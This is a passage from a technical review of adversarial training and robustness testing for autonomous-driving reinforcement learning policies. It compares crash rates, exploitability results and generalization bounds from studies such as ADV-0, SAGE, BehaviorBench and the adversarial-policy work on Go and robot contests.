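
where V_max is the largest possible return and KL is the adversary's divergence from the prior. At γ = 0.99, the fraction is 140. For runs of two million steps, the paper lists a "KL drift" of 0.27. If that is the divergence in the formula, and V_max is as low as 50, the permitted fall is about 3,600 points for drivers that earn about 45. To limit the fall to 5 points, the divergence would have to be below about one in two million. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance, even about real traffic, and it does not address a new adversary that departs further from the prior.

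### Fresh adversaries in robot contests and Go

Researchers have run the fresh-adversary test more thoroughly in games. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied it to simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo wrestling through self-play. The new adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as the frozen players had, yet they won reliably, with movements that looked random and uncoordinated.

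In one contest, a runner had to get past an adversarial blocker. The runner did better when it could not see the blocker's position, so the blocker evidently won by confusing the runner's network rather than by standing in the way. Retraining the runner against this blocker made it robust to that blocker only. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that beat it.

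A highly skilled agent can still be exploitable. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat it in more than 97% of games by leading it into serious blunders, although the adversaries did not play Go well by ordinary standards. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

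In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that policies trained against a single adversary, as in RARL, were highly exploitable by new ones, and proposed training against a population instead. In the motorway game, for example, a driver that faces one adversary that cuts in and another that closes from behind gains nothing by specializing against either.

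*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) measured how much training against a population helps in two simple games. New adversaries needed more training steps to exploit players trained this way, and larger populations gave more protection, but attacks remained possible. The fourth step of the test therefore includes the amount of training the attacker needed. A driver that can be exploited only after a hundred million steps is more robust than one that can be exploited after one million, even if both end with the same return.

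Later work on Go was less encouraging. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defended programs had not learned to resist even the general type of attack they had trained on.

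These results make it unwise to assume that a driver is robust because it beats the adversary it trained with, but they do not show how serious the problem is on the road. A wrestling robot can move in any way its joints allow, while a traffic prior would exclude most random and uncoordinated movement.

### ADV-0's drivers against several attackers

The ADV-0 paper tested each kind of driver against several attackers on 100 unseen scenes. The crash rates are averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms:

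| Training traffic | ADV-0's attack | CAT's attack | SAGE's attack | Rule-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0's attacks | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| CAT's attacks | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Log replay | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every test, including those with attackers not used in their training. Against ADV-0's own attack, how far their crash rate fell below that of replay-trained drivers depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm, from 3.5 percentage points with GRPO to 15 with PPO.

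These results show that what the drivers learned transfers to other attackers. They do not measure exploitability, because none of the other attackers learned to defeat these drivers. Even the 28.9% in the column for ADV-0's own attack seems to come from the weaker starting version of the adversary, which picks harmful trajectories but has had no preference learning. The average returns and safety costs behind that column are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the starting version.

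The paper also tested drivers against the strengthened adversary, though it gives only returns and costs for this test:

| Driver | Starting adversary | Strengthened adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the evolving adversary | 44.60 | 43.47 |
| Trained against the starting adversary | 41.03 | 39.01 |

Strengthening the adversary lowered the return of ADV-0's own drivers by only 1.13 points, or 2.5%, which is within the variation between random seeds. The drivers may still have weaknesses that this test missed, because the strengthened adversary appears to come from the original training process and may be the same kind of opponent they had practised against. The paper's account of the test does not mention freezing the finished driver and training a new adversary against it.

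The small drop could also mean that strengthening adds little to the attack. In a separate test on an ordinary driver trained on log replay, choosing harmful trajectories from the original generator lowered the return from 51.65 to 41.99. Preference learning lowered it only slightly further, to 39.13, and raised the crash rate from 36.3% to 40.7%. This adversary had six versions, each named after an algorithm. The PPO version caused the fewest crashes even though the tested driver used PPO, so there is no sign that the attack was tailored to that driver.

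The simulated drives used to check ADV-0's return estimates suggest that a more thorough search would find more damaging attacks. In those drives, the driver's average return was 43.2 against a randomly chosen candidate trajectory and 27.6 against the worst of the 32 simulated in each scene, a drop of 15.6 points. Some of these drivers were only a quarter of the way through training, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the finished ones, but it is about 14 times the loss from strengthening the adversary.

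The attacker in the paper's tests of scenario generators also had less information than in training. It saw the driver complete the scene once in log replay and then committed to a fixed path, whereas in training it could use the driver's five latest drives. A comparison of methods for estimating the driver's return includes one labelled "replay-only", which presumably uses the same limited information. The attacks chosen with it left the driver 5.7 points above the worst available result, compared with 2.3 for the method used in training. If the tests of finished drivers followed the same procedure, they understated what even the existing generator could do.

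Testing ADV-0's trained driver against a fresh adversary would probably take little compute. Preference learning added 1.4 hours to a full training run on two graphics cards, so an equally long attack on a frozen driver might take a few hours, including the extra simulation. The attacker could start from the original traffic model, learn from simulated returns and continue until the driver's return stopped falling.

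### Do drivers do best against their own generator?

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* gives a similar cross-comparison for SAGE. The first three columns of results show crash rates, and the last shows the average return under SAGE's attack:

| Training traffic | SAGE's attack | CAT's attack | Rule-based attack | Return, SAGE's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
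| SAGE's attacks | 31% ± 2 | 30.7% ± 3.7 | 33.4% ± 3.8 | 45.1 |
| CAT's attacks | 37% ± 4 | 29.8% ± 5.0 | 38.9% ± 4.4 | 37.7 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% ± 2 | 34.8% ± 2.8 | 29.3% ± 4.3 | 33.0 |
| Log replay | 44% ± 6 | 45.4% ± 5.1 | 46.1% ± 4.6 | 41.3 |

For each attack, the drivers that trained on it crashed least. The paper reasonably treats this as a reason to test drivers on other generators. But the lead over the next-best drivers is only 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, within the spread of the results. CAT's drivers show the clearest sign of specialization, crashing in 29.8% of episodes under CAT's attack and 38.9% under the rule-based one.

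The ADV-0 results differ. Drivers trained on rule-based attacks crashed more under the rule-based attack than CAT's drivers did (27.9% against 26.1%), and ADV-0's drivers crashed less than CAT's drivers under CAT's attack. Training against an attack evidently doesn't always give a driver an advantage under it, and the general quality of the training may matter more. SAGE's drivers also had a curriculum that the others in the SAGE study may have lacked, so their broad robustness may not come from the attacks themselves.

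The last column shows why the test should report the return as well as crashes. Under SAGE's attack, drivers trained on rule-based attacks crashed less than replay-trained drivers, but they completed only 50% of their routes, compared with 62%, and earned 33.0 points instead of 41.3. Their lower crash rate suggests they were harder to exploit, but the game defines exploitability by return, and by that measure they did worse.

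### Half of the test at a T-intersection

One driving study, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), did train an adversary from scratch against frozen drivers. It placed three camera-based cars at a T-intersection in the CARLA simulator. Two were drivers that had to go straight across. They trained for 300,672 steps without an adversary and then hit no other cars in testing. The third car, the adversary, had to turn left. It trained against one of the frozen drivers for 57,728 steps, about 19% as many as the drivers had.

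Sharif and Marijan trained two versions of the adversary. Both earned reward for making progress and for errors such as leaving the road, but one also earned a large reward for collisions. After testing the drivers, the researchers retrained them for 133,888 steps with the adversary present and tested them against the same adversary again. The table gives the results for both drivers. The collision rate is the average rate of collisions with cars within a test episode:

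| Adversary's reward | Collision rate before retraining | Collision rate after | First collision before | First collision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and leaving the road | 19%, 10% | 26%, 39% | 60 s, 28 s | 92 s, 114 s |
| Leaving the road | 55%, 40% | 8%, 7% | 14 s, 15 s | 15 s, 14 s |

A modest amount of adversary training easily disrupted drivers that had looked perfect around each other. The adversary without a collision reward did the most damage, and it also affected a driver it had never trained against. This suggests that researchers should try more than one attacker objective, because rewarding the failure directly may not find the worst cases.

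Collisions with cars fell sharply for drivers retrained with the adversary rewarded for leaving the road, but rose for drivers retrained with the one rewarded for collisions. Sharif and Marijan explain that the drivers often could not recover from deliberate collisions, so they did not learn to avoid them.

Even the successful retraining did little to delay the first collision, which still came after about 15 seconds and would usually end the trip on a real road. The researchers say the drivers recovered afterwards and continued safely, so part of the improvement may come from spending less time in contact with other cars, not from fewer crashes.

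The study does not train another adversary against the retrained drivers, and leaves the effects of retraining the adversary to future work. This is the most important step for assessing exploitability, and in the robot contests the repaired players failed again at this step. The study also covers only one intersection and reports no variation across training runs.

### Any opponent or a plausible road user

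A driver's exploitability depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In the left turn with three outcomes, the driver lost 1.1 points to the best KL-penalized adversary at temperature 100 and 27.4 at temperature 10, so a reported loss is of little use without the temperature.

The tests in the SAGE paper show the same trade-off for a driver trained by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic. Lower penalties mean more realistic attacks:

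| Attack | Scenes with a crash | Penalty for unnatural behaviour | Penalty for unrealistic motion | Penalty for crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 65.6% | 2.2 | about 114 | 6.1 |
| CAT | 30.3% | 8.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 28.4% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| SAGE, mildest | 11.2% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The rule-based attacker caused more than twice as many crashes as CAT or SAGE, but its motion was far less realistic. Its success shows that the driver has weaknesses, but gives little indication of how often a real car could exploit them. SAGE's most aggressive attacks caused almost as many crashes as CAT's while staying closer to normal driving and crossing fewer lines. SAGE's 28.4% is therefore the more worrying result for safety among ordinary road users.

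Exploitability by any opponent still matters if somebody might attack the car on purpose. Measuring it can also expose a flaw in the network that milder traffic would trigger only rarely. But a driver can't be expected to survive everything a simulated car can do, and some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. A solvability check would help separate those from the driver's mistakes.

Limiting the attacker to plausible behaviour does not make the test easy. Human experts could reproduce the attack on KataGo, so people may also be able to exploit a driving weakness found by a machine. Someone who discovered that a car always yields to a certain move could use it every day without causing a crash or doing anything unusual by human standards. The traffic prior would give the move a low probability if few people made it when the data was recorded, but it could become more common once people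 learned that it worked.

In most of these driving tests, the attackers also could not react as a person would, because they chose a path before the episode. A human driver can see the other car hesitate and then decide to go. A realistic test should therefore include an adversary that responds at every step but stays close to human actions, as well as one that selects whole trajectories. Running both at several realism limits would show whether the driver's return collapses only under bizarre attacks or already under behaviour it could meet in ordinary traffic.

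## Whether the trained driver does better in ordinary traffic

A driver can be hard to exploit and still drive badly on an ordinary trip, where nobody is trying to make it crash. The real question is how it would do among people. Testing that directly is slow and dangerous, so researchers mostly use substitutes. The table orders the possible tests roughly from least to most realistic:

| Test | Other road users | Main weakness |
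|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recordings of people | They cannot react to the driver |
| Unfamiliar simulated traffic | Models that react | They may not react as people do |
| Recorded near misses | Recordings or models, in scenes that were risky in reality | The danger may disappear when the driver takes a different path |
| Mixed reality | Simulated cars fed to a real vehicle's perception system | No people |
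| Public roads | People | Dangerous moments are rare |

The order is rough because a test can be more realistic in one way and less in another. A mixed-reality test uses a real car, but its traffic may behave less like human drivers than recorded traffic does.

Log replay counts some crashes that a person would have prevented. It also misses some of the problems that strange driving causes, because a replayed car never swerves or brakes in surprise.

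### ADV-0's drivers under log replay

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives the following results for 100 unseen scenes of replayed traffic, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, adversary keeps learning | 15.9% ± 1.9 | 74.2% | 49.6 |
| ADV-0, generator stays fixed | 16.7% ± 2.4 | 71.9% | 46.4 |
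| CAT's attacks | 18.3% ± 2.6 | 72.0% | 46.5 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% ± 1.8 | 68.2% | 42.8 |
| Log replay | 20.9% ± 3.0 | 69.2% | 42.9 |

In ordinary traffic, ADV-0's drivers crashed in about five fewer scenes out of 100 than the replay-trained drivers, even though the latter had practised in exactly this kind of traffic. ADV-0's drivers also got further along their routes, so they did not avoid crashes by driving too cautiously. *From Attacks to Curricula* reports that AlignADV's drivers improved in ordinary traffic too.

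Choosing harmful trajectories by itself lowered the crash rate by 4.2 percentage points. Letting the adversary learn lowered it by another 0.8 points, which is less than the spread between runs, but it made a clearer difference to route completion and return.

The other cars never give way in either this test or ADV-0's training, so the test cannot show whether the drivers would wait too long among people who would have let them in. The drivers also still crash in one of every six nine-second scenes, which would be unacceptable on a road, even if some of those crashes happen only because replayed cars cannot brake.

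### Self-play drivers among unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a test suite, to find out whether drivers can handle traffic they did not train with. It tests self-play drivers, so its results are not direct evidence about CAT, ADV-0 or other methods with an explicit adversary.

The suite has two sets of 1,000 Waymo scenes. For the interactive set, the researchers picked the scenes with the most crossing paths, close encounters and nearby cars, and favoured those in which the driver had to turn or change lanes. They drew the other set at random. In each scene, the driver under test controls one car and a traffic model controls the other vehicles. The driver's score for the scene is

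$$(1-\text{at-fault crash})\,(1-\text{off-road})\,(\text{goal reached})\times(0.2\,C+0.5\,A+0.3\,M)$$

The first three terms are each 0 or 1, so a driver that causes a crash, leaves the road or misses its goal scores zero. C measures comfort and falls when the car accelerates or brakes abruptly. A is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and M measures how close it stays to the middle of the lane. The researchers average the scores and multiply by 100.

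The self-play driver trained with a simple reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. Its results on the interactive scenes depended heavily on the traffic:

| Other traffic | Score | At-fault crashes | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the driver | 59.53 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| SMART, which imitates people | 48.50 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| IDM | 46.69 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
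| Log replay | 38.81 | 21.2% | 63.7% |

When driving among copies of itself, the driver scored close to the maximum possible for its driving style. Its average comfort, alignment and centring were 0.25, 0.73 and 0.64, which combine to about 0.61, so it would have scored only about 61 even with success in every scene.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that pure self-play drivers overfit to the traffic they train with. Their lower scores in other traffic are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because self-play traffic seems to be easier for every planner. A planner that drives by IDM scored 20.52 among self-play cars and 15.05 among other IDM cars. Moving from self-play traffic to IDM traffic reduced the self-play driver's score by 22%, compared with 27% for the IDM planner and 17% for SMART.

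The at-fault crashes support the conclusion better. The self-play driver's rate was eight times as high among IDM cars as among copies of itself, while the IDM planner's rate barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.7%. But SMART's rate also rose, from 3.5% to 14.3%, and SMART learned from recorded human driving, not self-play. IDM traffic may therefore be hard for learned drivers in general.

Log replay gives the clearest sign that the self-play driver relies on others to make room. The driver caused crashes in 21.2% of replayed scenes, compared with 8.7% for SMART. Some of this difference arises because SMART reached only 46.4% of its goals and so completed fewer difficult manoeuvres. A person might also have braked in some scenes where the replayed car kept going.

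Among IDM cars, the driver missed its goal in 19.8% of scenes. Most of these failures happened because it ran out of time or another car hit it, which also ends the episode. At-fault crashes and leaving the road account for failures in at most 4.4% of scenes.

The results in SMART traffic are probably the most useful for judging how the self-play driver would do among people, because SMART is the traffic in the suite most like human drivers who react. It scored 0.74 on the WOSAC realism measure, compared with 0.80 for recorded human driving, 0.67 for IDM and 0.64 for the self-play cars. The self-play driver scored 11 points lower in SMART traffic than among copies of itself.

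### More training did not close the gap

To check whether longer training would help, the researchers trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps, or about 320 years of driving at ten steps a second, and tested versions saved along the way. When the drivers were among copies of themselves, their at-fault crash rate stayed near zero. Among IDM cars, it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. The gap between the two rates was larger when the reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

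This makes sense if the copies developed the same conventions early in training. Further training then makes each driver better at following those conventions but doesn't reward it for learning others.

The result applies to self-play with one fixed reward and a small network of about 600,000 parameters. Gigaflow, whose policy did well on benchmarks with IDM traffic, uses a network about ten times as large, trains for much longer and varies the reward weights between road users. Distelzweig and colleagues expect varying the weights to help. They trained a policy this way, but used it mainly to create cautious, normal and aggressive traffic and did not include it in their main comparison of planners.

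The self-play driver did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. It scored 44.34 among cautious cars and 58.44 among aggressive ones, with at-fault crash rates of 5.9% and 0.9%. Slow, hesitant cars can block the road, and a driver trained among assertive copies of itself has had little practice with them. This is a reason to include overly cautious cars as well as aggressive ones when training a driver for ordinary traffic.

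### Routine scenes and a hybrid planner

In the randomly chosen scenes, which are closer to everyday driving, the self-play driver scored lower than PDM, a rule-based planner that follows its lane. PDM scored 60.86 in SMART traffic and the self-play driver 56.46, and PDM was also ahead in every other kind of traffic. But in SMART traffic the self-play driver reached 89.0% of its goals and PDM only 64.6%, because PDM cannot change lanes. PDM's higher score came from smoother and tidier driving, with a comfort score of 0.89 compared with 0.27 for the self-play driver. Which driver is better in ordinary traffic therefore depends on how much one values reaching the goal over a smooth ride.

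Distelzweig and colleagues combined the two. At each step, their hybrid planner works as follows:

1. PDM predicts that every other car will keep its present velocity for four seconds.
2. It generates 15 ways of following the lane at different target speeds and scores each for safety, progress and comfort.
3. If at least one has a positive score, the car follows the best one.
4. If all 15 score zero, the planner takes the eight actions that the self-play policy considers most promising, simulates each for one second and chooses the best.

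The hybrid had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of scene set and traffic. It scored 0.16 points below the self-play driver in interactive scenes where the traffic was copies of that driver. Among IDM cars in interactive scenes, the hybrid caused crashes in 0.5% of cases instead of 4.0%, but it reached fewer goals (66.7% instead of 80.2%).

Part of the higher score comes from the fourth step, which ranks the simulated actions by the benchmark's own formula. The drop in crashes is more convincing, but the hybrid still depends on cooperative traffic. Under log replay, it caused crashes in 14.6% of interactive scenes.

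On nuPlan, the self-play driver scored 67.24, while the rule-based planner PDM scored 92.13 and a hybrid of the two scored 92.49. The three scored similarly on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed difficult scenes, with 42.10, 41.68 and 43.24 respectively. Adding the learned policy to PDM therefore made little difference on either benchmark.

BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it would miss the violations that the Tartu team found. Its pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements.

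An obvious next experiment is to run drivers trained with CAT and ADV-0 through the same suite. There is little evidence on how adversarially trained drivers perform in unfamiliar reactive traffic, and even the transfer tests of socially adversarial training included some traffic the drivers had already encountered.

### Recorded scenes with little margin

The ADV-0 paper also tested drivers on held-out Waymo scenes that its researchers selected for danger or rarity. A scene qualified in one of four ways:

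- The time-to-collision fell below 0.4 seconds.
- One vehicle reached a spot less than a second after another had left it. Researchers call this interval the post-encroachment time.
- A vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s², or its *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeded 4 m/s³.
- The vehicles followed paths unlike those in most other scenes.

These scenes come from real driving, not from an adversary, but not all of them are near misses. A scene could qualify with jerk below 5 m/s³, BehaviorBench's threshold for discomfort, or with an unusual path that posed no danger.

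The researchers tested each driver with traffic that reacted and traffic that did not. The times are the average shortest time-to-collision:

| Training traffic | Time, reactive | Near misses, reactive | Time, non-reactive | Near misses, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0's attacks | 0.99 s | 63% | 1.53 s | 61% |
| CAT's attacks | 0.83 s | 83% | 1.42 s | 75% |
| Rule-based attacks | 0.86 s | 74% | 1.60 s | 69% |
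| Log replay | 0.59 s | 90% | 0.98 s | 85% |

Drivers trained with any of the three adversarial methods left more room than those trained on log replay. This is some of the best evidence that practice against invented attacks carries over to situations that occurred on real roads. ADV-0's drivers also drove more smoothly, with an average jerk in reactive traffic of 1.65 m/s³, compared with 2.78 for the replay-trained drivers. They therefore did not gain their extra margin by braking violently.

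ADV-0's lead over the other adversarial methods is less certain. The paper describes ADV-0's drivers as having the highest safety margins, but the drivers trained on rule-based attacks had a longer average time-to-collision in non-reactive traffic. Their average had a spread of about half a second, so neither method clearly leads on that measure. ADV-0's lower near-miss rate is more consistent across the two kinds of traffic.

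A lower near-miss rate also doesn't necessarily mean better driving. The paper defines a near miss as coming close without colliding, so a driver that crashed instead, or stopped well short of every junction, would lower its near-miss rate. Crash rates and route completion would help rule out those explanations, but the headline results for these scenes include neither. The better log-replay results make it unlikely that ADV-0's drivers simply crashed more or froze, but those results come from different scenes.

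### What ADV-0's generalization bound can guarantee

The ADV-0 paper also tries to connect simulation to real traffic by proof. The earlier calculation with the reported KL drift of 0.27 let the driver's return fall by about 3,600 points between the adversary's traffic and real traffic, but that drift came from especially long training runs. A friendlier assumption is a KL divergence of only 0.01. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest possible return of 50, the permitted fall is still

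$$\frac{0.99\times\sqrt{2}}{0.01}\times 50\times\sqrt{0.01}\approx 700$$

A driver that earns 45 against the adversary would then be guaranteed a return of at least −655. The calculation already assumes that no return can be below −50, so the theorem gives no new information about the driver's return.

The companion theorem about safety costs has the same problem. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, but the theorem's bound on the increase is 1,400 at the same KL divergence.

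The bound is so loose partly because the proof adds up the difference between the two kinds of traffic at every step. In the implementation, the adversary chooses one trajectory before the drive begins, which allows a simpler argument. If J(Y) is the driver's return against trajectory Y and never exceeds 50 in size, changing the distribution of trajectories from q to p changes the average return by at most

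$$\sum_Y |p(Y)-q(Y)|\,|J(Y)|\;\le\;50\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

For a KL divergence of 0.01, this is about 7 points, so the driver would have a guaranteed return of 38 in traffic that follows the prior. That guarantee is meaningful but still weak on safety, because a driver could lose 7 points on average by forfeiting a 50-point trip in 14% of episodes.

Neither version applies to real traffic without a further assumption. The theorem is stated for real traffic, but at the decisive step the proof replaces it with traffic from the pretrained model, on the grounds that the model is a close approximation. The paper's discussion instead assumes only that real traffic lies within some distance of the model, and calls this a strong assumption. The bound then needs another term for that distance, which nobody has measured. The distance matters most for rare behaviour, and the logs used to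 train the model contain little of it.

If the prior matched real traffic, the best guarantee would come from an adversary that never departed from it, because the KL term would be zero. Engineers could then just train and test in traffic drawn from the prior. The theorem therefore does not explain why training against harder traffic should improve ordinary driving. The more likely reason is the practical one given earlier, that ordinary traffic provides too few dangerous moments to learn from.

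### A real car among virtual traffic

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology have tested an adversarially trained driver on a physical vehicle, according to Liu, Ci and Xu's (2026) article for the university, *HIT Team Led by Prof. Yusheng Ci and Prof. Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress*. The method, GA2AD, trains background vehicles to endanger a driver whose internal workings they cannot access. It estimates the risk from individual vehicles and from the surroundings as a whole, keeps the attacks within a suitable range of intensity, and adjusts the difficulty as the driver improves.

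The university reports that GA2AD reduced collisions in simulation by 69.31% in normal tests and 55.24% in adversarial ones. The strongest jerks also became milder, by 21.23% and 42.35%, and average speed fell only slightly. If the normal tests resemble ordinary traffic, GA2AD's benefit there is larger than ADV-0's, which reduced crashes by about a quarter under log replay. But the university's account doesn't include crash rates. A reduction of about 70% could be a fall from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%, and the first would prevent ten times as many crashes.

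In the physical tests, at the Heihe proving ground in northern China, the researchers fed virtual traffic into the perception system of a real car as it drove. The share of high-risk situations, those with a time-to-collision below two seconds, rose from 0.60% to 34.97%.

That increase shows that the method can create danger for a real car, but it does not measure whether the car drives better. A more relevant result is that, of the drivers tested, one trained with GA2AD and the algorithm DDPG had the fewest near-collisions and made the most evasive manoeuvres. Liu and colleagues do not give the counts or make clear whether the comparison included DDPG without adversarial training. If it did not, the benefit could come from DDPG rather than from the attacks.

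The tests show that such a policy can control a physical vehicle, with its delays and imperfect brakes. This was not guaranteed, because a policy that relies on instant braking in a simulator may fail in a real car. The tests did not measure whether people would understand the car's behaviour or how they would respond to it, since every other vehicle was virtual.

*A Curriculum Approach to Reduce the Dynamics-Related Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving* states the same limitation more explicitly. Its researchers trained a driver in two simulators of increasing realism and then ran it on a real vehicle with augmented-reality observations. The real-vehicle test covered a single controlled merge, and the study did not model complex interaction with human drivers.

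### No road trials of co-trained drivers

None of the studies described here tested a co-trained driver on public roads or among human participants. The claim that minimax co-training makes a car safer among people therefore rests entirely on simulation, recordings and virtual traffic.

A road trial would also need to be very large. If crashes happen at random, once every M miles on average, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−N/M), which falls to 5% when N is about three times M. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fatal crashes no more often than once per 100 million miles, engineers would need to drive it about 300 million miles without one. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar estimate of hundreds of millions of miles. Testing for less serious crashes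 takes less driving. About 1.5 million crash-free miles would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that a car has police-reported crashes no more often than the American average of one per 515,000 miles (829,000 kilometres).

Feng and colleagues propose shortening the test by adding occasional adversarial manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic, without biasing the result. The general idea is to weight each crash by how often its cause occurs in natural traffic, divided by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, and the test makes it happen in one of every 100. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the driver crashes in 10% of these cut-ins, it crashes once per 1,000 test encounters, which corresponds to once per million ordinary ones.

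The crash rates under attack reported for CAT and ADV-0 are not reweighted by how likely each trajectory is in ordinary traffic, so they don't estimate crash rates for ordinary driving. ADV-0 could in principle supply the weights, because its traffic prior and its adversary both assign probabilities to trajectories. The corrected rate would be only as accurate as the prior and would miss any dangerous behaviour that the test never produced.

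Reweighting also cannot show how people would react to the car, but a driving simulator in which a person drives another vehicle could, without physical risk. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that comes close to this. It combines virtual and physical testing and records drivers' behaviour and physiological signals under adversarial conditions. A useful study would have participants merge and cross junctions with driving agents trained on log replay, by self-play and against an adversary, without telling participants which was which. A few hundred encounters would be far too few to compare crash rates, but they could show how often each agent forces a person to brake hard and how often it waits when the person has already made room.
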